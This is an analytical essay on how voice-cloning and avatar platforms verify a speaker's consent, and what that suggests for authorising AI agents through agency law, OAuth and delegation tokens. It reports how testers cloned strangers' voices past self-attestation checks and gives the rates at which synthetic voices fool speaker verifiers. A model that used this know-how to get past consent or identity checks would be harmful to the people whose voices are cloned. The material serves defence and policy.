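# Consent to synthetic voices and avatars, and what it suggests for authorising AI agents

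## Permission to imitate a person and authority to act for one

A synthetic likeness is computer-generated speech, image or video that reproduces an identifiable real person's voice or appearance. Companies such as ElevenLabs, which clones voices, and Synthesia and HeyGen, which make video avatars, sell tools for producing one. The same tools can make people appear to say things without their agreement, so these companies have had to build ways to check consent, limit what customers do with a copy, and withdraw it later.

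AI agents, a newer kind of product, carry out a person's request using tools, websites or accounts. They buy, write, book and sometimes speak in that person's name. Their makers face some of the same practical problems as makers of synthetic voices and avatars. A shop or an airline dealing with an agent has to work out whether a real customer sent it, what that customer allowed it to do, and whether the permission still stands.

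### A narrator and a traveller

Suppose an audiobook narrator records samples of her voice and lets a company clone it. A publisher who has never met her can then upload a manuscript and get back ten hours of narration that sounds like her. Michael Caine made a roughly similar deal when he licensed his voice to an AI audio company, according to Film-News.co.uk's *Michael Caine 'narrates' audiobook with AI clone*.

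The narrator is the likeness owner, the person whose voice or face the system reproduces. The company that makes and stores the clone is the platform, the publisher is its customer, and the book's listeners are the audience. The narrator wants money and some control over what her voice is used to read. On ElevenLabs' marketplace, where users share clones of their own voices with other customers, her pay depends partly on how much text those customers turn into speech and on their price plan. Under ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum*, last updated in March 2026, she earns nothing from customers on the free plan. The publisher wants a voice it can use without legal trouble, and listeners have an interest in knowing whether they are hearing a person.

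Any of them can be harmed. The narrator may find her voice reading a book she would have turned down, or lose work to her own clone. Weber (2026), in *From cloning romance authors to YouTube piracy, AI is transforming audiobooks*, reports that voice actors worry about both the loss of skilled jobs and cloning that infringes their vocal rights. Customers can be harmed too, as the train operator ScotRail was after it introduced an AI announcer from the supplier ReadSpeaker in early 2025. According to Pavis and Lees, in *AI human avatars*, the voice was a clone of the actor Gayanne Potter, made without her knowledge or consent. ScotRail had only bought the system, but it faced possible litigation and damage to its reputation. For audiences, the main danger is a convincing fake that persuades them to believe or pay for something.

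Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent to book him a flight to New York on Friday for less than $400. He is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. The company that runs the agent is the agent provider. The airline is the relying service, the business that receives the agent's request and must decide whether to honour it.

Real bookings can involve more parties than that. On 12 November 2026 four companies announced that an agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight in a live transaction. Booked AI ran the agent, Travelport supplied the booking system, Mastercard handled the payment and Basis Theory kept the card details in a vault, so the agent never had access to the card number. The user approved the exact booking and price before paying, according to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026). It was a demonstration, and the companies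 gave no date for a commercial launch. Business travel also involves an employer. American Express Global Business Travel already lets Claude, Anthropic's assistant, make corporate bookings, according to PYMNTS's *Amex Lets Claude Book Corporate Travel* (2026). An agent told to book "within company policy" still has to find out whose policy applies and what it restricts. Mills (2026) raises this difficulty in *Seeking Value*, part of a series sponsored by the consultancy Cognizant.

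When an agent buys a plane ticket, the traveller can end up paying for the wrong day or city, and the airline can face a passenger who denies ordering the ticket and wants a refund. If a thief sends the agent, the victim may be someone who has never used an agent.

An airline can also refuse to deal with agents at all. The day before the Mastercard announcement, United Airlines banned them from making reservations, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules (CBS News, *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*). The contract wording quoted by Schlappig (2026) in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* covers software that acts for a passenger "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". A traveller could therefore give his agent clear permission and still be unable to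 use it at United, whereas the narrator's permission takes effect without her listeners' agreement.

### How a clone is made

Cloning software builds a stored model or profile from a sample of a person, then generates new output on request. The sample can be very small. ElevenLabs needs about a minute of audio for its quick method and 30 minutes to three hours for its higher-quality one, according to its *Instant vs professional voice cloning*. With the longer recordings, the company trains a dedicated model, which usually takes three to six hours, according to its *What is the difference between Instant Voice Cloning and Professional Voice Cloning?* Other methods skip that training by turning a clip into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes how a voice sounds, and feeding it to a general speech model along with the text. This allows cloning from seconds of audio, according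 to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), and the model in the *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) can work from a list of only 192 numbers. Because the software stores a description of the voice rather than a recording, the clone can speak sentences the person never said. Video avatars are also starting to need less source material. Synthesia is replacing personal avatars that learned a person's movements from filmed footage with ones built from a single photograph, according to its *Personal Avatars from photo*.

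### Consent and authority

A minute of someone's audio is easy to get, and having it doesn't prove that the speaker agreed to have their voice cloned. Platforms therefore ask for separate evidence of consent. HeyGen's *Recording your Consent Video*, for example, requires the person shown in an avatar to record a live consent video, even if someone else is ordering the avatar.

Consent here means permission that makes it lawful or acceptable to use someone's likeness in a way that would otherwise wrong them. In the United States the relevant law is mostly the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial use of one's identity. According to *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026), a person who sues typically has to show that the defendant used her identity without consent, for commercial advantage, and that harm resulted. Her consent would defeat that claim. A jury awarded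 Bette Midler $400,000 after Ford and its advertising agency hired a backup singer to imitate her; had she agreed, the same advertisement would have been an ordinary endorsement. Rijo notes that licences set limits of medium, territory, product category and duration, and that use after the term ends is unlicensed. Pavis and Lees find no UK-wide right over one's likeness, only partial protection from data protection law and a few other rules, so British users and performers rely heavily on contracts.

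Authority, unlike permission to imitate, is a power that a principal gives an agent to change the principal's own legal position. When an agent with authority buys a ticket, the traveller owes the fare and is bound by the airline's cancellation terms, just as if he had bought it himself. But if the narrator's voice clone reads aloud a book containing an offer to buy a house, she has no obligation to buy one.

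Lawyers distinguish two forms of authority, and the difference matters a good deal for agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the standard American definitions. It summarises the common law, and courts often consult it, though it does not bind them.

- An agent has **actual authority** if, at the moment it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed to it that he wants the action taken.
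- An agent has **apparent authority** if a third party reasonably believes that it may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

Actual and apparent authority both rest on a reasonable belief that can be traced to the principal. The agent must hold that belief for actual authority, and the third party must hold it for apparent authority (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2025).

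Suppose the agent ignores the $400 limit and buys a $600 ticket, which it had no actual authority to do. If the traveller had earlier connected the agent to his airline account, and the airline saw no spending limit when he did, the airline could argue that he had led it to think the agent could buy at any price. If that argument succeeds, he has to pay for a ticket he had forbidden, and any complaint he has is against the agent provider. The airline's case would be much weaker if it had only the agent's assurance that $600 was fine, because the agent, not the traveller, would have created that belief. The traveller could also be bound by a purchase made after he cancels, because telling the agent to stop ends its actual authority, but under the Restatement its apparent authority lasts for as long as the third party can reasonably believe it is still authorised.

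These definitions fit software awkwardly. The Restatement describes agency as a relationship between two persons who both assent to it, and it is unclear what it would mean for a program to reasonably believe something. The distinction is still useful because it separates what the traveller told his agent from what he showed the airline, and a good authorisation system has to keep the two consistent.

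ElevenLabs separates consent from authority in its contract. Someone who shares a voice under the Voice Library Addendum "authorizes" the company to make it available to others, but this is consent as defined above, because it lets other customers generate speech with the clone. Under the closing terms, taking part does not create an employment contract, a partnership or "a contract of agency". That label would not settle the question in court, but it fits the arrangement, since the narrator has let people use her voice without giving anyone the power to sign anything for her.

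One phone call can involve both permissions. The Addendum also allows ElevenLabs to offer shared voices to businesses that build conversational agents on its platform, for which the voice's owner earns at most one cent a minute. A caller might then hear the narrator's voice quote a price for a plumbing firm the narrator has never heard of. The firm needs her consent to use her voice, but the authority to quote the price has to come from the firm itself.

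### How software gets permission to use an account

An airline cannot observe what the traveller intended, so it needs evidence of the agent's authority in a form it can check. OAuth, a widely used web standard, addresses a smaller version of this problem by letting a user permit one piece of software to act on an account held elsewhere. The older method was to give the software the account password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this: the software had to store the password, it got far more access than it needed, the user could cut it off only by changing the password, and a break-in at any company holding the password exposed everything the password protected.

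Here is how OAuth would work if the traveller's agent wanted to check his calendar:

1. The agent sends him to a sign-in page that the calendar company runs or trusts.
2. He signs in there. The agent never sees his password.
3. The page shows him what the agent is asking for, for example to read his events but not to change them.
4. He approves, and the agent receives an access token. This is a string of characters that stands for a particular scope (the set of things the agent may do) and a particular lifetime.
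5. The agent presents the token with each request, and the calendar company checks it before answering.

When the token expires, the agent may be able to get another without asking him again, if the company has also issued it a refresh token. The new token cannot have a wider scope than he approved.

This is enough for a calendar. A flight is harder, because OAuth scopes are usually broad categories that the service defines in advance, and "New York on Friday, under $400" is unlikely to be one of them. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They write that an agent can get access to a calendar in the way people already know from other applications, but a user who pastes a card number and a budget into the prompt relies on the AI system to obey the budget and resist attempts to trick it. They suggest that the user instead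 authorise the agent at particular booking services that store the card securely and enforce a spending limit. A service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific user, and that the user has permitted this specific action. They propose carrying that information in delegation credentials, which are signed digital statements that extend OAuth. Google, Visa, and OpenAI with Stripe have since produced protocols for agent purchases, which *Provable Authority* (2026) surveys.

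### When a mechanism carries over

Whether a tool that works for voice clones should also be used for agents depends on what problem it solves, what conditions make it work, and whether those conditions hold for agents. If they all do, the tool works for agents too. If only some do, it may work with changes, but it fails if the condition it most depends on is missing.

ElevenLabs' Live Moderation setting lets voice owners limit customers' ability to make their voices say objectionable things. When it is on, ElevenLabs checks the text that customers want spoken against a list of prohibited categories, though it does not guarantee that it will catch everything. To the extent that this works, it is because ElevenLabs receives the whole request as text before it generates any audio. An agent provider can also read what its agent is about to send. But when an agent books a flight, that message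 may be only "confirm", and the price and conditions may be on the airline's page, so the message alone may not show the provider what the traveller is accepting.

The biggest difference of this kind is where the work happens. According to *What is a custom avatar*, customers cannot take an avatar out of Synthesia; the company hosts it, and only finished videos leave. ElevenLabs can pay voice owners by the number of characters generated because it can count them. So a single company usually holds the clone, sees each request for new output and can switch the clone off. However, the company cannot see everywhere a finished video goes after it is downloaded, and a clone that someone builds with software on their own computer has no host.

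Agents mostly have to work outside their provider's systems to get anything done. In the holiday example from South and colleagues, one agent might browse the web for recommendations, search for flights through software interfaces and message an airline's own agent in a chat window. The provider may see what its agent sends, but it does not run those other systems and cannot cancel a booking that an airline has already accepted. The airline sees only its own part of the trip. A limit on the agent therefore has to reach the other companies in a form they can check for themselves, or one of them has to be able to stop the transaction. In the November demonstration, Mastercard's system tied the user's approval to the purchase at the payment stage, and according to FinWave Japan the payment would not have gone through if the two had not matched.

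## Checking that the person agreed to be cloned

Platforms use about five kinds of check to work out whether a narrator agreed to be cloned or somebody copied the narrator's audio from a podcast. Stronger checks tend to cost more, turn away more honest customers and collect more data about the speaker.

### A ticked box

The weakest check is self-attestation. The user ticks a box or types a name to state that they have permission, and the platform doesn't verify the statement. This proves only that someone using the account made the claim. It has some use afterwards, because a user who lied has broken the platform's terms and can lose the account. But if the user also signed up under a false name, the person whose voice they copied may have nobody to pursue.

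In early 2025 this was the usual check among cheap products. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests consumer goods, picked six free or inexpensive voice cloning tools with a range of safeguards. Its March 2025 report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, lists them as Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice with each tool, using publicly available audio.

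*Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), the organisation's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that the researchers easily succeeded with four of the six products. Those four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) asked only for a ticked box or a similar statement. Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a specific phrase first. NBC Miami counts five products with easily bypassed safeguards, because the researchers also got past Resemble AI's check. Descript did best on this measure, although it was one of four companies that let people open an account with just a name, an email address or both.

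The test showed that an ordinary user needed no special skill to clone a stranger's voice. It was small, covering one voice and six products, and could not measure how often people misuse these tools.

Sixteen months later the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, made a similar accusation against Speechify alone in its *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated 27 July and prepared by law students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Testers opened accounts on the free and paid tiers of Speechify's ordinary app and on Speechify Studio, its product for making voice-overs. They tried cloning a private person's voice and the voice of a public figure who had not licensed it. Speechify asked them to tick a box and enter a name, but verified neither. Studio also showed a script for the speaker to read, but the complaint alleges that it never compared the recording with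 the script. If so, the reading was no better evidence of consent than the ticked box. The testers then supplied text modelled on known scams, including a false tax demand and a grandchild pleading for bail money, and the tool read all of it aloud.

These are allegations by a group that wants regulators to act. The document is still headed "Draft Complaint", though a press release from the Consumer Federation of America (2026) says the group filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission and attorneys general.

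Speechify has since dropped self-attestation from its API, which lets other companies' software use its voices. Until 23 September 2026, developers could meet the consent requirement by sending a name and an email address. Since that date, Speechify has required a recording of the speaker from every customer. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* says the company gave developers less than its standard 12 months' notice because it regards cloning without checking that the speaker agreed as "a safety liability".

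Speechify's changelog (2026) dates the first announcement to 13 August, 17 days after the complaint. The complaint may have prompted the change, but Speechify gives safety as its reason, and its engineers may have started the work much earlier. The new rule also covers the API, whereas the testers used the app and Studio. It does not apply to existing cloned voices, so a voice that someone cloned in August under an invented name does not have to pass the new check.

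### A set statement, spoken aloud

A spoken statement lets the platform compare the speaker's voice with the voice to be copied. OpenAI asks for two recordings before it will copy a voice. In one, the voice actor reads a set sentence, available in 16 languages. The other is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to imitate. OpenAI rejects the first recording if the words depart from the script at all, and rejects both if the speakers do not match.

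The second test is speaker verification, which automatically checks whether two recordings come from the same person. The software typically turns each recording into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding, then calculates a similarity score for the two embeddings. It reports a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors, but also more genuine speakers who have a cold or are using a different microphone.

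A pass is decent evidence that the person in the sample once said the sentence. This is better than a ticked box, since hardly anyone has a reason to say it in a podcast or a lecture. But because the sentence never changes, the recording doesn't show when the person said it or for which project.

The wording of the consent statement determines what the person has agreed to, and OpenAI's wording is broad. The speaker claims to own the voice and to "consent to OpenAI using this voice to create a synthetic voice model". The statement doesn't specify the customer who will use the voice, a purpose or an end date. OpenAI also lets the customer use one consent recording for several voices if the same actor is making several attempts. If a narrator read the statement for an audiobook, the wording would also cover a second voice that the publisher made for telephone advertising. She would need a contract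 to rule that out.

Microsoft requires a more specific statement for its "personal voice" feature. Speakers give their first and last names and say that they are "aware that recordings of my voice will be used by" a company they name. The customer types in the speaker's name and the company's name, and can't change either later. The company name has to match the one in the recording, so if a different company submitted the same recording, a listener would hear the wrong name. The statement still doesn't include a purpose or an end date.

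Another weakness of Microsoft's sentence is that the speaker says only that she is aware of the plan, not that she agrees to it, so the narrator could truthfully read it about a clone she objected to. Microsoft calls the recording explicit consent, and a person who makes it for this purpose usually will be consenting. But OpenAI's sentence is better on this point, because the speaker says "I consent".

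Neither company's check applies to a synthetic voice made without a recording. OpenAI lets customers create a voice from a written description, such as a warm, unhurried adult voice, and asks for no consent recording because there is no speaker to record. It tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person and warns that the voices may not be unique, so one could resemble a real person's by accident.

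### A phrase issued on the spot

A consent challenge is a new phrase or code that the platform chooses and the speaker must read aloud while recording. Because the words are new, a recording of them is unlikely to exist already.

Speechify's API now works this way. The customer's software sends the speaker's full name and gets back a phrase with an identifying number. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the software sends Speechify that recording and the voice sample to be cloned. Speechify transcribes the recording, checks the transcript against the phrase, and checks that the speaker is the person in the sample. The API returns separate errors for the wrong words, the wrong speaker, and a recording that is silent or too short. According to Speechify, each phrase works once, expires quickly and is tied to one customer's account. It advises developers to request the phrase only when the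 speaker is ready to record.

These rules fix much of what is wrong with a set sentence. The narrator's recording shows that she spoke after a particular customer asked for permission, and another customer can't submit the same recording. But the rules don't settle what the permission is for. An expiring phrase limits how long the narrator has to agree, but the publisher may keep using her voice for years afterwards.

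A challenge could also state more of what the speaker is agreeing to. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published a demonstration in which a language model writes a sentence of about 20 words for each speaker. The sentence names the cloning model and adds a remark on an everyday topic, so that it is new and has enough variety of sounds for cloning. Hugging Face's blog post *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) recommends taking the audio straight from a microphone and refusing uploads. In the basic version, the software clones the voice from the consent recording, so it doesn't need to check that two recordings have the same speaker. This only suits cloning methods that can work from a sentence or two, and the post describes the design as "not foolproof".

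For its higher-quality clones, ElevenLabs accepts only the account holder's own voice, which it checks by having them read lines aloud. An honest person can still fail this check. ElevenLabs' *Professional Voice Cloning* advises customers to use the same or similar equipment as in the training audio, to speak in a similar style, and to read each line only once, since repeating it can cause a failure. Anyone who runs out of attempts has to wait 24 hours or contact support.

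### Live video

Makers of video avatars can check a face as well as a voice. D-ID, one such company, accepts consent statements only through a webcam. The person reads a script that includes a changing passcode. D-ID transcribes the speech and compares it with the script, uses face recognition to compare the person with the footage for the avatar, and uses an outside company's tool to compare the voices. An impostor would have to pass all three checks in one recording.

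D-ID then saves the consent to the customer's account and offers to reuse it for later avatars. So the passcode shows only that the person was present for the first avatar, not that they know about later ones. If a presenter records a statement in January for a training video, her employer may not need to ask her again before making another avatar in June.

HeyGen is stricter. It requires a new consent video, less than 30 seconds long, for every avatar made from video footage, and the person must submit it with the footage. Someone in another city can scan a QR code and record on a phone. The person must read HeyGen's text exactly, and some versions of the text include a code. However, Enterprise customers may upload a video file instead of recording live.

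There is a case for that exception, since a company that sells to large businesses knows who its customers are and has contracts with them. But an employee of a large business may find it hard to refuse when a manager asks for an avatar of her. Requiring a live recording on her own phone would at least ensure that she was asked directly.

Video checks can fail too. Testers defeated the identity check in Sora, OpenAI's video app, soon after the app launched in 2025.

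### Deciding who may use the tool

The remaining approach is to have people vet the customer before a voice is cloned. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026) describes a speech model that can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. Customers must apply to Microsoft for access to that feature and can submit the speaker's recorded statement only after approval. OpenAI likewise limits voices made from recordings to eligible customers, who must go through its sales team, and allows each organisation at most 20 such voices.

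An application gives the platform information about the customer, and the speaker may play no part in it. Approval gives the platform a known business that it can hold responsible and cut off. This partly makes up for OpenAI's and Microsoft's use of set statements, which look weak beside D-ID's passcode if you compare only the recordings. An anonymous user with a free account doesn't pose the same risk as a business that has signed a contract, and a platform could reasonably ask more of the anonymous user.

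Consumer Reports recommended a milder version for the whole industry. Brookman told the senators that companies should collect names, email addresses and credit card details to trace fraudulent audio to a user, and should consider supervising the cloning themselves instead of offering do-it-yourself tools. Staff also handle some cases that software gets wrong. At ElevenLabs, support workers can investigate a failed verification and reset the customer's attempts if everything looks correct. This helps an honest narrator with a new microphone, but the result depends on how carefully the support worker checks.

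The rules on wording and reuse compare as follows.

| Platform | What the speaker says | How the platform gets the recording | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Set sentence naming OpenAI | Customer uploads a file | Several voices, if the same actor makes several attempts |
| Microsoft | Set sentence naming the speaker and the customer | Uploaded file, or recording made in Microsoft's portal | Customer can select a speaker it has already registered |
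| Speechify (API) | New phrase each time | Customer's software sends it before the phrase expires | None |
| D-ID | Script with a changing passcode | Webcam only | Later avatars |
| HeyGen | Set text, sometimes with a code | Webcam or phone; Enterprise customers may upload a file | New video for each video-based avatar |

### What a match leaves open

Speaker verification can show that the same voice appears in two recordings, but not whose voice it is. Microsoft asks the speaker to state a name and the customer to type one in, but the names will still match if both use the same false name. To establish a legal identity, the platform would need something from outside the recordings, such as a passport.

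A matching voice is also weak evidence that the person understood the request. A narrator who reads the unfamiliar phrase "synthetic voice model" between two pages of sample text may take it for part of the script. Or she may understand it but read it because her agent told her the job depended on it. She may also agree sincerely but have no right to, because she has already sold exclusive rights in her voice to another company.

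Asking someone to read a phrase aloud also doesn't show whether they are an adult. ElevenLabs prohibits cloning a minor's voice. In one of the letters that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published in April, Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company how it enforces that rule.

Some people are entitled to a clone but can't pass the stronger checks. Hugging Face gives the example of people who have lost the ability to speak and use a clone to talk in their own voice again. They may have hours of old recordings but be unable to read out a new phrase. A platform that serves them needs another way to confirm consent, probably with a human reviewer and medical or family evidence, and has to prevent other people from using it to avoid the stronger checks.

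### How often checks let the wrong people through

A company might say that its check stops 99% of dishonest requests. How much that protects people depends on how many requests are dishonest to begin with, and on how many honest ones the check turns away. Let *p* be the share of requests made without consent, *a* the share of those that the check accepts, and *r* the share of honest requests that it rejects. Then the share of accepted requests that lack consent is

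P(no consent | accepted) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*))

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 requests, of which 2% are dishonest, and its check wrongly rejects 3% of the honest ones. That leaves 9,506 honest clones. If the check accepts 1% of the 200 dishonest requests, two get through, and about 0.02% of the resulting clones lack consent. If it accepts 60% of them, 120 get through, and about 1.2% of the clones lack consent. With no check, the share would be 2%, so the weaker check reduces it by less than half.

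These inputs are illustrative, and the results depend heavily on *p*, the share of requests that are dishonest. If that share were one in five, as it might be on a free service popular with scammers, and the check accepted 60% of dishonest requests, about 13% of clones would be made without consent.

Even the good check in this example rejects 294 honest people to stop 198 dishonest ones. The honest people complain or cancel, while the people whose voices the check protected never find out. A company that listens only to its customers will therefore be under pressure to loosen the check.

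Researchers have measured acceptance rates similar to the 60% used in the formula. Developers usually judge a speaker verifier by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. In *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026), a verifier had an equal error rate of 1.0% on recordings of real people. At that threshold, it accepted 51.7% of synthetic voices that imitated particular speakers. At a threshold that let in 5% of human impostors, it accepted 89.1% of the synthetic ones. If 51.7% replaces 60% in the formula, about 1.1% of accepted requests lack consent.

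*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) found the same pattern with a verifier whose false acceptance rate in ordinary use was only 0.01%. Clones from all three cloning systems tested got past it at high rates. This isn't very surprising, since a verifier measures how alike two voices sound and a good clone sounds like the person.

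The usual remedy is to add a detector, a second program that looks for signs of synthetic speech. *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* does not test one, but notes that it might well catch voices that the paper's verifier accepted. Some detectors do very well on public tests. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper by a company that sells a detector, quotes academic leaderboard results for ASVspoof 5, a collection of real and fake speech. Four commercial detectors, from Modulate, Resemble AI, Whispeak and Hiya, had equal error rates between 0.38% and 0.79%.

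If detectors did as well on live consent recordings, *a* would be back near 1% and the problem would be mostly solved. But a detector learns from the fakes in its training data. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a system that combines speaker matching with fake detection. Its equal error rate was 2.08% on SpoofCeleb, its training collection, which contains about 2.4 million synthetic clips from 23 speech generators. It did much worse on other collections. Its cost score, where lower is better, rose from 0.0375 on SpoofCeleb to 0.40 on ASVspoof 5. Commercial detectors with broader training may hold up better, but ASVspoof 5 dates from 2024, and a good score on it is weak evidence that a detector will catch fakes from a speech generator released last month.

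The weights behind that kind of score depend on a guess about *p*. The calculation in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) assumes that 5% of attempts use synthetic speech and about 1% come from human impostors, and it gives a wrong acceptance ten times the weight of a wrong rejection. If *p* were 6% and the other numbers stayed the same, the check that accepts 60% of dishonest requests would leave about 3.8% of clones without consent.

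None of these experiments tested a platform's whole consent process. A fresh phrase and live capture should make fraud harder than in the laboratory, but unlimited retries would make it easier. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, a dishonest user would have a nearly 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. ElevenLabs' 24-hour wait is useful for this reason, though it must annoy honest customers.

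The companies could supply the missing numbers. Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs to ask how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected, and how many of those it caught only after the clone existed. She also asked for the success rate of its "no-go voices" system, which is meant to stop people from cloning certain public figures. She raised the same concerns about scams in a letter to Lovo. With those answers and an estimate of the undetected attempts, outsiders could replace the invented percentages in the formula with real ones.

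### The check collects biometric data too

A platform has to measure two voices or faces to compare them, and some laws treat the measurements themselves as sensitive. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act covers voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting either, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and how long it will keep the data, and it must get a written release. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation forbids using biometric data to uniquely identify a person unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

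A narrator who agrees to be cloned hasn't necessarily agreed to the voice comparison used to check her consent, so the platform has to ask her about it separately before running it. D-ID uses an outside tool for voice matching, which may also raise the question of which companies handle the data.

The check is meant to catch a stranger who uploads the narrator's voice and reads the phrase himself. To discover that the voices differ, the platform may measure hers without her knowledge or agreement. The comparison protects her, and a regulator might well accept it, but her consent can't be the legal basis for it. The platform could reduce the problem by deleting the measurements as soon as a match fails, though it would then find it harder to recognise the next attempt to clone her voice.

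Some companies avoid the risk by refusing certain customers. ElevenLabs bars Illinois residents from its Voice Library, probably because of the state's biometric law. Speechify refuses voice-cloning API requests from some jurisdictions but doesn't say which law prompted the rule. It determines the jurisdiction by the location of the server that sends the request, which may be far from the speaker whom a biometric law would protect.

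## Proving that a person authorised an agent

When a publisher asks to clone a narrator's voice, the platform needs evidence that she agreed. An airline that receives a booking from software needs evidence of the three facts South and colleagues list: that the requester is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. Any of these can be true without the others. A scammer's agent may identify itself as an AI agent but lie about whom it works for. A traveller's own agent may request a ticket he told it not to buy.

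### What a login leaves unclear

The quickest way to let an agent book a flight is to give it the traveller's airline password, or to let it work in a browser where he has already signed in. The airline sees a customer's account in use and has good reason to assume that the customer is using it. It can't tell whether the user is the traveller, his agent or a thief. If the traveller has set the agent a $400 limit, the airline can't see that either, because a password opens the whole account. Sharing the password also weakens the evidence linking the booking to the traveller, because that link assumes that only he knows it.

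The records don't help afterwards either. *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026), an explainer from WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that the log shows the user's name whether a script ran, an agent acted or somebody stole the session. People still share credentials with agents, and *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as a common pattern. Its main concern is finance and health care, where a business may later need to show who did what.

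Failing to disclose an agent can cause harm even when everyone is honest. South and colleagues imagine a physician whose agent signs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and opens the full patient record, which includes a specialist's video assessment. The agent can read only text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the agent had been identified to the portal as text-only, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

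### Separate tokens for the person, the agent and the permission

South and colleagues propose to establish each fact with its own signed token. They build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that many websites use to let people sign in with an account from Google or another company. That company, the OpenID provider, issues a signed statement about who has signed in. In the proposed system, the traveller signs in to his provider and registers his agent there, though an agent company could handle the registration in the background. He then authorises the agent, which can present three tokens to the airline:

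- The user's ID token carries information about the traveller. It is the same token that OpenID Connect already uses for everyday logins.
- The agent-ID token carries information about the agent. It may contain only a unique identifier, or also the agent's capabilities, its limitations and its relationships to other AI systems.
- The delegation token contains the permission. It refers to both ID tokens, for example by a hash, which is a short string computed from a token that changes if the token changes. It should also have an expiry time or an address where the airline can check for revocation, and it can include limits, a summary of the agent's goal and an address for logging what the agent does. The traveller signs it.

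The airline checks that the signatures are valid and the references match. A thief could not attach the traveller's delegation token to a different agent, because the hash would be wrong. A thief who copied all three tokens might still get through, unless the airline also made the agent prove that it held a secret key.

The traveller's signature is the hardest part to get. Few people have a signing key or know how to use one, so the agent company would probably manage it for them. South and colleagues suggest that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could act as OpenID providers without changing what users see. The airline would then largely be trusting the agent company's claim that its customer had approved. That may be good enough for a plane ticket, since the company is easy to find and has a reputation to protect. But if the traveller complained that the agent had acted without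 his permission, the main evidence would come from the company he was complaining about.

The "particular person" may also be only an email address, because the framework accepts one as a way to identify the user. Speaker verification has a similar gap.

### Acting for Alice and impersonating Alice

OAuth already has a standard way to identify both a person and an agent in one token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how software can trade one token for another and distinguishes impersonation from delegation.

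Suppose an agent works for a customer called Alice. With impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies only Alice, so a service that receives it can't tell the agent from Alice. This is still safer than sharing a password, because the token can be limited in scope, expire quickly or work only once. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that the agent is acting for Alice.

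To request delegation, the software sends two tokens to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. One represents Alice and the other represents agent B. If the server accepts them, it can issue a token with contents like these:

```
{
  "iss": "example-login",
  "aud": "example-airline",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-b" },
  "scope": "book-flights",
  "exp": 1796472000
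}
```

The "sub" (subject) entry identifies Alice, whose rights the agent is using, and "act" (actor) identifies agent B. Without the "act" entry, this would be an impersonation token. The "iss" entry names the issuer and "aud" (audience) names the service that should accept the token. The "exp" entry is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here noon UTC on 5 December 2026.

A related entry, "may_act", goes in a token about Alice and names a party that is allowed to act for her. When agent B asks for its own token, the authorisation server can check whether "may_act" names agent B before issuing one. The "act" entry, by contrast, records that agent B is now acting for Alice.

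Neither entry proves that Alice agreed. Under the standard, each organisation decides whom to trust and when to issue such a token. An employer could set up its server to let agent B act for every member of staff, and the tokens would look the same. A token is evidence of Alice's consent only if the server first asked her, on a screen that told her about agent B.

### Naming the agent on the consent screen

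An ordinary OAuth consent screen names the application requesting access. One application may run several agents, so Alice could approve a travel app without learning which agent would spend her money. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, proposes adding a "requested_actor" entry to the application's request. This entry identifies the agent, so the consent screen can show its name. After Alice approves, the application must send an "actor_token" that authenticates the agent in order to collect the access token. A service can also start this process when an agent attempts access without permission, so Alice is asked when the agent needs access.

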